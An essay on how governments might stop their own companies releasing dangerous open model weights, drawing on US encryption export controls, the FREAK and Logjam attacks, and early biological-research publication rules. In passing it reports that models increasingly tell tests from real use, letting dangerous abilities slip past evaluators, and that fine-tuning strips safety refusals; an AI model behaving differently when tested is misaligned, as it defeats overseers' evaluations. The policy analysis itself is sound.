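# How states restrain their own companies from releasing dangerous model weights

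## What it means to stop a company from releasing model weights

The software behind a chatbot consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers that the program uses. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The developer sets them through training, which means running trillions of fragments of text (tokens) through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its output. Training is the expensive part. Once it is done, anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the company that made it.

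Companies offer models to the public in two main ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and customers send and receive text through an app or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call open-weight models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, consider the term wrong for most of these models because the developers keep back the training data and process. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights only to researchers the company has vetted.

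Governments worry about weights because capable models are dual-use, meaning they can serve ordinary purposes or cause serious harm. A model that finds security holes in a hospital's software helps both the engineer who wants to close them and the criminal who wants to get in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. These safeguards work best while the developer runs the model itself.

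### Why a release cannot be undone

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a model's host can do when something goes wrong: monitor use, limit how much each customer uses the model, investigate abuse, cut off users, update the safeguards, or shut the model down. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it published the weights, and existing copies would keep working even if it stopped distributing the model. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases.

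A state that wants to keep model weights from spreading has to care about how its companies guard them, as well as what they choose to publish. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it offered to researchers it approved case by case. The next month, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The file was soon available through a variety of torrents, the news site CyberScoop reported. Torrents pass pieces of a file between users' computers, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone also filed a request on Meta's code page for the company to add a torrent link. A team at Stanford had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and was withholding its weights while it talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the site of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked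 file while conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms. Meta had never decided to publish the weights to the world, but the leak had the same effect.

People who copy a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that scan requests and answers, are separate from the model, and anyone running it on their own machine can leave them out. Others are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone with the weights can remove these refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own. Developers have tried to make models resist this, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have reversed such protections with fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers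 can at most make this laborious. Users also weaken the refusals by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data can have that effect.

A sturdier approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to unlock. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about biological threats, but also one in which it had little effect on gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge.

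The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see how people use the copies they download, so it cannot detect a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to a user. It cannot make sure that the model's output carries a watermark. If it finds a flaw, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

The difference between open and hosted models is partly one of degree. Users trick hosted models into forbidden answers as well, and researchers have stripped safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. Very large open models are also somewhat easier to control than small ones. Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight release to that date, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Tse and colleagues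 therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report on open weights that big models tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal takedown requests more effective against them. These advantages last only until somebody compresses the model or a smaller one matches its capabilities.

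### Where a state can act

The earliest a state can act is before training, usually by requiring companies to report their models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission of a model above a certain size. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expected even companies that were only planning such a training run in August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. A notice alone doesn't prevent a release, but it lets officials know which companies to watch before there are any weights to leak. A government could go further and require a licence to train.

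A state has the most power after training and before release, when experts can test the model and only the developer has it. At this point a government can ban publication or require a licence, so that the company can't release the weights until an official approves. It can also require a filing, in which the company registers the model and submits documents, as China does for many AI services. If officials can refuse the filing, the company is in much the same position as if it needed a licence.

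Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added such a control for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Export controls are poorly suited to open weights because they developed around shipments from one seller to one buyer in a known country. Posting weights online makes them available everywhere at once, so an export control that covered posting would amount to a ban on publication at home too.

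A government can also order hosting platforms to take a model down, or forbid them to list models that lack some approval. Most people get open weights from a few platforms, especially Hugging Face. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 at more than 200,000. Takedowns from these platforms don't remove copies shared by torrent, as LLaMA's weights were. They make a model harder to find, which hinders casual users but hardly affects determined ones.

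Once a release has caused harm, the remaining restraint is liability, meaning a court makes the company pay damages. Damages do not undo the release, so liability is useful here mainly because the prospect of paying may make a developer more careful beforehand. But Casper and colleagues point out that an open model is often modified several times, in several countries, before anyone gets hurt, which makes it harder to settle who is responsible. Developers' own licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which users allegedly put to Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

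### How thresholds work, and what they miss

All of these rules have to define which models they cover, and governments have mostly done so with numerical thresholds. These measure either a model's size, counted in parameters, or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act takes a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which the Commission has translated into roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and China's 2026 draft export controls set their own thresholds.

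For a standard language model the Commission's guidelines offer a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training procedure works backwards to correct the weights.

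DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gives its size as 1.6 trillion parameters and its pre-training data, the bulk text it learned from first, as 33 trillion tokens. Putting those straight into the formula yields 6 × (1.6 × 10^12) × (33 × 10^12), or about 3.2 × 10^26. That is some thirty times the EU line, and it is wrong. The formula assumes a "dense" model, in which every parameter works on every token. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, about 49 billion parameters. The better estimate is therefore

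6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

which is just under 10^25.

Whether the model stays under the threshold depends on how its compute is counted, though the counting method doesn't change what the model can do. The gap is only about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the sum leaves out everything DeepSeek did after pre-training, which EU law also counts. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined them by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. The guidelines let a company leave out the compute that went into the parent models of a distillation, and on a plain reading that could exclude the specialists' compute. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so a reported 9.7 × 10^24 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25.

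*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives four reasons to base rules on compute. Compute has tended to rise with capability, it tracks cost and so the rules fall on the richest companies, outsiders can check it, and a company can estimate it before the model exists. The last reason matters a great deal when release is irreversible, because a rule that waits for evidence of harm takes effect only after copies have spread.

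Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, however, and it is becoming less reliable. Every year, better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically costs less than one percent as much as pre-training, and that distillation can produce a comparable model far more cheaply than training from scratch. Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the European nor the American thresholds attached any duty to that computation. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro, whose pre-training fell below the European threshold, was only three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning.

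Parameter counts are a worse measure. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them on any one token, so the total overstates the number in use by a factor of about 27.

The alternative is to test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use, and testers can miss a dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Compute seems sensible as an easy first filter, with some other method used to decide which models are dangerous.

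### What a restriction gives up

Researchers who study how models work inside need the weights, because a programming interface gives them only the outputs. Outsiders can test a developer's claims about an open model without asking permission, and DeepSeek's earlier R1 model gave independent safety researchers access to a system close to the best. Hospitals and banks can run open models on their own premises to keep confidential records in the building, and security teams can do the same when they look for flaws in their own systems. People adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, and small firms build on them without paying to train their own. Tse and colleagues also see a political benefit, because open weights spread the capacity to build and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories.

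Nobody has a good estimate of what all this is worth. Özcan and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 percent to national output in the long run, which is suggestive at best because software code and model weights are different goods. The loss from a restriction depends mostly on how capable a model must be before the restriction applies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep weights open for all but the most capable tier of models, which would preserve most of the uses above.

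The harder problem is that no state governs every developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's page of measurements, put open models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. In October it put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, with a Z.AI model leading the open ones. Can a state use its law to stop one of its own companies from publishing weights the state judges dangerous, before the first copy gets out? If it can, does that achieve anything while companies elsewhere keep publishing models that are only months behind?

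## American controls on cryptography, 1975 to 2000

Between 1975 and 2000, the United States government tried to keep strong encryption away from foreigners. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone holding the right key, a secret number, can read it. Like a set of model weights, an encryption program is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing, and it is dual-use, because the same software protects bank transfers and terrorists' instructions equally well. The National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and secures the government's own, pressed hardest for control.

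Until the 1970s the NSA had a near monopoly on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published "New Directions in Cryptography". Older systems required both parties to hold the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver beforehand. Diffie and Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. According to an internal NSA account quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford* magazine, the two men had used no secret material, but the agency regarded their technique as classified.

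*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, lists the NSA's reasons to worry about open research on cryptography. Such research could teach foreign governments to build codes the NSA could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, and expose weaknesses in American codes. Code machines also stay in service for decades. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030.

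### The warning letter of 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the society, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with more work from his group. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. He gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the agency's director that summer, denied any attempt to suppress research and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

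Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether publishing was a crime. Schwartz thought it was not, and found only one statute that a prosecutor might plausibly use, the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The act required a licence to export munitions, including cryptography with military uses, and could be read broadly enough to treat a public talk about an algorithm as an export. Schwartz doubted that such a case would survive the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He also told Hellman that if a court convicted him, he would have to serve any prison sentence himself.

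Schwartz advised against letting Hellman's two doctoral students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own results, partly because Stanford might find it hard to justify paying their legal bills. So at Cornell that October the students stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks. The letter that led to this change had no official standing, and the government took no action.

The letter did not stop the new methods from spreading. In August, before the symposium, *Scientific American* described RSA, an encryption system by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people did.

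In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the arms rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private researchers to get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas, as Meyer had said they did. Such a requirement is a prior restraint, a government ban on publication imposed in advance, and American courts accept such bans only in extreme cases. The department kept the memorandum private until a House subcommittee made it public in February 1980.

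### Secrecy orders on inventors

The government had more control over people who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an invention kept secret if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". An inventor who publishes anyway risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Each order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it.

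The House Committee on Government Operations reported in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the Patent Office received 107,409 applications in fiscal year 1979, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings, usually because the government or a contractor had filed them, and 43 covered applications with no markings. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

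In 1978 two of these orders became public scandals. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device, and his university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received an order, requested by the NSA, that forbade him to discuss the device with anyone except federal agents. The order included no reason, duration, or instructions for appeal. It also required him to report the names of people who had received his technical report, although the department secretary may have mailed copies to anyone who asked. Newspapers took up the case, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June.

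Carl Nicolai and two fellow inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order at about the same time, for a cheap device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. The NSA was divided over the order. According to its declassified history, which a reader quoted in the comments under Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, neither the research directorate nor the staff responsible for protecting American communications wanted one. One senior official argued that so many similar techniques were already public that it was too late to keep the technology secret. The eavesdropping side of the agency wanted the order anyway, and Inman chose, in his words, to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, after Nicolai had accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Inman later told Congress that the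 dispute had been excellent advertising for the scrambler.

Inman said that if Davida had gone to an academic journal instead of the Patent Office, nobody would have considered a secrecy order. The main weakness of the Invention Secrecy Act as a way of controlling knowledge is that it reaches only people who apply for a patent. The power still exists, and by one count 5,915 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2020.

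### The voluntary review of papers

Inman wanted controls that would cover journals. An internal panel told him that he could leave things as they were, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation from researchers and companies. He first asked Congress for a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies information about nuclear weapons as soon as anyone creates it. The NSA's own history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free trade from military restrictions and the Carter administration was loosening the Pentagon's control over most things.

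The National Security Agency (NSA) also tried to influence cryptography through research funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much of the academic work in the field, and in 1977 two NSA officials visited it to ask for "coordination". An NSF programme officer agreed to send them relevant grant proposals but refused to accept unexplained advice against funding. The NSA had already let through the most important proposal, the one that led to RSA. According to the agency's history, the application was worded so generally that the reviewers did not see the threat.

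In 1980 Inman, the NSA's director, wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results of two new grant proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The NSA offered to fund Adleman's work itself. Adleman feared that it would then classify his results, and the NSF funded him instead, on condition that he withhold any potentially classifiable findings for up to sixty days while they were reviewed. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant and negotiated different wording.

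The American Council on Education, with NSF money, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring researchers to submit papers to the NSA but rejected the idea. Its members had not sought security clearances and felt they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed, and they expected more cooperation with a voluntary system. In 1981 they proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply.

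Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that could be used against real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and in both cases the agency and the authors reached a solution that satisfied everyone. This was a good result, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also had experts who could tell a dangerous paper from a harmless one. Even so, the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip past, and a voluntary system offered no protection against an author who declined to submit a paper.

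The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. By then the ideas were public, and the government had shifted to controlling the products that used them.

### Export licences and the 40-bit key

The State Department kept encryption on the United States Munitions List, so a company needed an arms licence to sell it abroad. This was a serious problem for software companies, which wanted to ship one program to the whole world. In 1992 they negotiated a compromise under which the government would quickly approve mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* also puts the dividing line in the rules before 1996 at 40 bits, with products above that on the Munitions List.

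A bit is a single 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and an attacker with no better method must try them one by one. Each extra bit doubles the work. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It was made for a government-approved cipher with 56-bit keys, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but assume a similar machine for other ciphers. On average the attacker finds the key halfway through the list, so for 40 bits the time is

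2^40 ÷ 2 ÷ (9 × 10^10 per second) ≈ 6 seconds

and the same sum gives very different answers for longer keys:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.6 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^19 years |

A machine a trillion times faster would still need about 60 million years to find the 128-bit key. In practice, therefore, 128-bit keys stopped everyone who had to guess the key, while 40-bit keys stopped only people without much computing power. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations and a couple of larger computers. The NSA presumably needed much less time. The 40-bit limit protected foreign customers from nosy competitors but, as intended, let a large intelligence agency read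 their messages.

The NSA tried to persuade IBM, which designed DES in the 1970s, to cut the cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. The Senate intelligence committee cleared the agency of tampering with the design, and in 1979 Inman called it "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Documents declassified later supported the critics on the key's length.

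### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their e-mail. Later versions used 128-bit keys. Friends posted the program on American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and copies soon circulated abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported munitions without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges or explanation, so no court decided whether putting a program on an American computer that foreigners can reach counts as exporting it.

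The investigation was hard on Zimmermann but did nothing to retrieve the program. His supporters also made the rules look foolish. In 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP, the text that programmers write and read, as a book, which the government did not treat as a munition. In 1997 volunteers legally shipped printed copies of a newer version to Europe, scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program there.

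The Clinton administration accepted that people would get strong encryption but tried to preserve the government's ability to decrypt it. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with 80-bit keys. The manufacturer gave each chip its own unit key, and two government agencies each held half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. When a call began, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the unit key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the unit key, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

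The Clipper chip attached a block of data to each call to help police decrypt it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip verified this block with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, which took under an hour, and then make a strongly encrypted call that the police could not open. Weak demand was a bigger problem for Clipper. Few private customers wanted a telephone to which the American government held the keys, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one.

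The administration then tied exports to key recovery, which gave the authorities a way to obtain the key. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose rules took effect at the end of that year. Companies could export products of any strength if the products had key recovery. They could export 56-bit products without it for two years if they submitted plans to develop it. The new rules also addressed a question the PGP investigation had left open. They treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the person posting it took precautions to keep foreigners out.

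Export officials normally consider foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a controlled item from suppliers in other countries. But Clinton's order declared that exporting encryption could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. It also excluded encryption software from the usual rule that published software is free of control. Source code could still leave the country freely in print, but not on a disk.

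### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition, and at first treated even his academic paper as one. After Bernstein sued in 1995, the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence, but not the source code.

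Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's replacement scheme. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers write source code to explain their ideas precisely to one another, much as mathematicians write equations. It found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over that speech, set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no meaningful review by a court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mostly a tool for making a computer do something. The ruling's limit to source code matters for model weights, because the majority gave no opinion on object code, the version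 that only machines read.

In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Judge Patel, who dismissed what remained of it in 2003.

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to put some encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted needed an export licence. It let him export a textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but only on paper. He sued and lost in the trial court, which held that source code is primarily functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

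The Sixth Circuit didn't strike down the rules, though. It said that courts should consider what the code can do and ask whether the restriction serves a substantial government interest without burdening more speech than necessary. Officials would have to show that the harm was real. By then the Commerce Department had changed its rules, so the court sent Junger's case back to the trial judge to consider the new ones. In 1996, a trial judge in Washington had sided with the State Department, which let a cryptography textbook leave the country but refused to let the engineer Phil Karn export the code printed in it on a floppy disk.

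No appeals court left in place a binding decision that the encryption controls were unlawful. Both appellate opinions make it fairly clear that an open-ended licensing scheme for source code was legally vulnerable, but they don't settle whether a narrower scheme, with clear standards, short deadlines and access to a judge, would have been upheld.

### Why the controls ended

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey at George Washington University, gives the best count of foreign products. The researchers searched the web, buyers' guides and trade magazines, and posted requests for information on mailing lists. They identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. In all, 512 foreign companies made or distributed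 the products. At least 167 products used ciphers that support keys longer than the 56 bits of DES.

Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid part of the survey's cost, and two of the five researchers worked for a division of Network Associates, which sold PGP. The survey counted products, not sales or use, so a free program by one enthusiast could count as much as a bank's security system. The researchers had obtained a number of foreign products over the years and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, however, had reported that some foreign products were weaker than their labels claimed. But it also found that customers could not tell the difference and sometimes bought the foreign product because of the label.

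The count shows that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption without an American supplier. Much of that encryption was American in origin. Of the 167 strong products, at least 123 used Triple DES, which applies the American standard cipher three times. The government had failed to keep the methods secret in the 1970s. By the 1990s it was trying to restrict finished products built on methods that anyone could look up, which restrained American companies more effectively than it limited the spread of American knowledge.

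Those companies could point to losses. A subcommittee that advised the Commerce Department cited Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, which entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than the exported Netscape and Microsoft browsers had. By 1998 it had half of the European market, and encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue. Foreign firms advertised that American products came with red tape and possibly weak encryption. The subcommittee also complained that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that every American product had a back door. Washington's insistence on key recovery made that rumour easy to believe. These examples were chosen by people who wanted the rules changed, and they don't show the total loss.

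The government also faced other pressure to relax its controls. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee that included people with intelligence backgrounds, concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and recommended that the government gradually relax export controls but not abolish them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western states that coordinate export controls, loosened its own encryption rules in December 1998. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) found that few countries had strong controls on domestic use of encryption and that the general trend was towards relaxation. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that committees in both chambers of Congress reported out bills on the controls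 in 1999, but neither bill went further. Even the NSA came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would relax the controls, and on 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department published the new rules. Companies could sell retail encryption products of any key length to almost any country after a single technical review. People could post publicly available source code on the internet without waiting for permission, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that ran the system, lists the controls that remained: a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments,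 militaries and countries of concern.

The courts probably explain part of the government's decision to loosen export controls. It announced the change four months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and the new treatment of posted source code removed most of what Bernstein and Junger had objected to. But neither case concerned ordinary commercial software, which the government freed at the same time and which mattered far more to the industry. Foreign competition and the growth of online commerce seem to explain that better. Online shopping and banking needed encryption, so limits that had once affected mainly governments and spies now affected millions of customers. The internet also made the controls on free software nearly unenforceable, as the PGP case had shown.

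### What the controls achieved

The controls affected the encryption most people used, although anyone who looked for strong encryption could get it. The Commerce Department and NSA study found that American software still dominated world markets in 1996, and that export rules may have discouraged its makers from improving the security of general-purpose programs. As long as the standard browser came with 40-bit keys, most of its traffic used them, because few people install a special product to replace one that seems to work.

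Inman believes the damage he feared in the 1970s came more slowly than expected. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and others adopted the academic ideas late, so the NSA encountered less encrypted traffic than it had projected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. His account is only weak evidence that the restrictions delayed the spread of encryption. If demand was low anyway, some of the delay would have happened without them, and the intelligence records that could show how much the restrictions contributed are mostly still secret.

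Inman has changed his mind about the goal. Asked what he would do now, he said he would want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect company and government information, and he cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet design data. Hellman regrets deciding to fight the NSA out of ego, without asking whether the agency might be right.

### FREAK and Logjam

When Netscape designed the protocol that secures web traffic, now called TLS, it included "export-grade" settings with weak keys so that American browsers and servers could legally communicate with foreign ones. The rules no longer required weak keys after January 2000, but programmers left the settings in for compatibility with old software. People considered this harmless because modern browsers did not request these settings.

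In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, at the French research institute INRIA, and colleagues announced an attack called FREAK that made browsers use export-grade keys. An attacker sitting between a browser and a website, for example on a public wireless network, intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to request export-grade RSA. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit key. (RSA keys are longer than ordinary cipher keys because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every key.) Browsers should have rejected a weak key they had not requested, but bugs made several programs, including Safari and Internet Explorer, accept it. The attacker then factors the key and reads or alters everything that follows. Many servers kept the same temporary key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who factored it once could use the result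 for a long time. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian 2016) put the cost of factoring a key at about $100.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade RSA. On the day the weakness was announced, these made up 36.7 percent of servers with certificates that browsers trusted, 26.3 percent of all secure web servers and 9.6 percent of those at the million most popular domains. A week later the share among trusted servers had fallen to 6.5 percent. Sites still listed as vulnerable on 10 March included those of the United States Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan. The US government had required weaker encryption in products sold abroad, and this still exposed Americans fifteen years after the rule ended.

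These numbers measure how many servers were open to attack, and nobody knows how many connections criminals or spies intercepted. The share of vulnerable visitors is also uncertain. Adrian reports that 18 percent of 1.2 million test page loads came from vulnerable browsers, but the people who visited a site about FREAK in the days after the news were not a random sample.

The Logjam attack followed two months later and targeted the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. In its common form, the two sides agree on a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. One side picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*^*a* after division by *p*, and the other does the same with a secret *b*. Each can then calculate the remainder of *g*^(*ab*), which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work backwards from the transmitted numbers to *a* or *b*, which is extremely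 slow for a large prime, but export rules had limited the prime to 512 bits.

In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues exploited the fact that nearly all the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime *p*. After a week of computation on each of two common 512-bit primes, they could break any exchange that used either prime in about a minute. An attacker could steer a connection to a weak prime by changing the opening message, much as in FREAK, but without needing a browser bug. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the name of the setting it was using, so the browser accepted export-grade numbers as normal ones.

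About 8.4 percent of the million most popular secure websites accepted the export setting, and 92 percent of those used one of the same two primes. The developers of Apache, a widely used web server program, had built in the more common prime in 2005, five years after the export limit ended. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. In March 2016, a year after the warning, 1.8 percent of trusted servers still accepted the older export-grade RSA setting that FREAK exploited.

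## Controls on publishing dangerous biological research, 1985 to 2026

In the early 1980s, while the NSA was asking cryptographers to send it their papers, the Reagan administration wanted a rule covering university research in general. Officials feared that the Soviet Union and its allies were using American science to build better weapons. In 1982 a National Academies committee led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open publication.

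In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes industrial development and proprietary research. Under the directive, officials can control the results of fundamental research only by classifying them. An agency must decide whether the work needs to be classified before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically for the same purpose. If it has not classified the work, it may not restrict how the researchers carry it out or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

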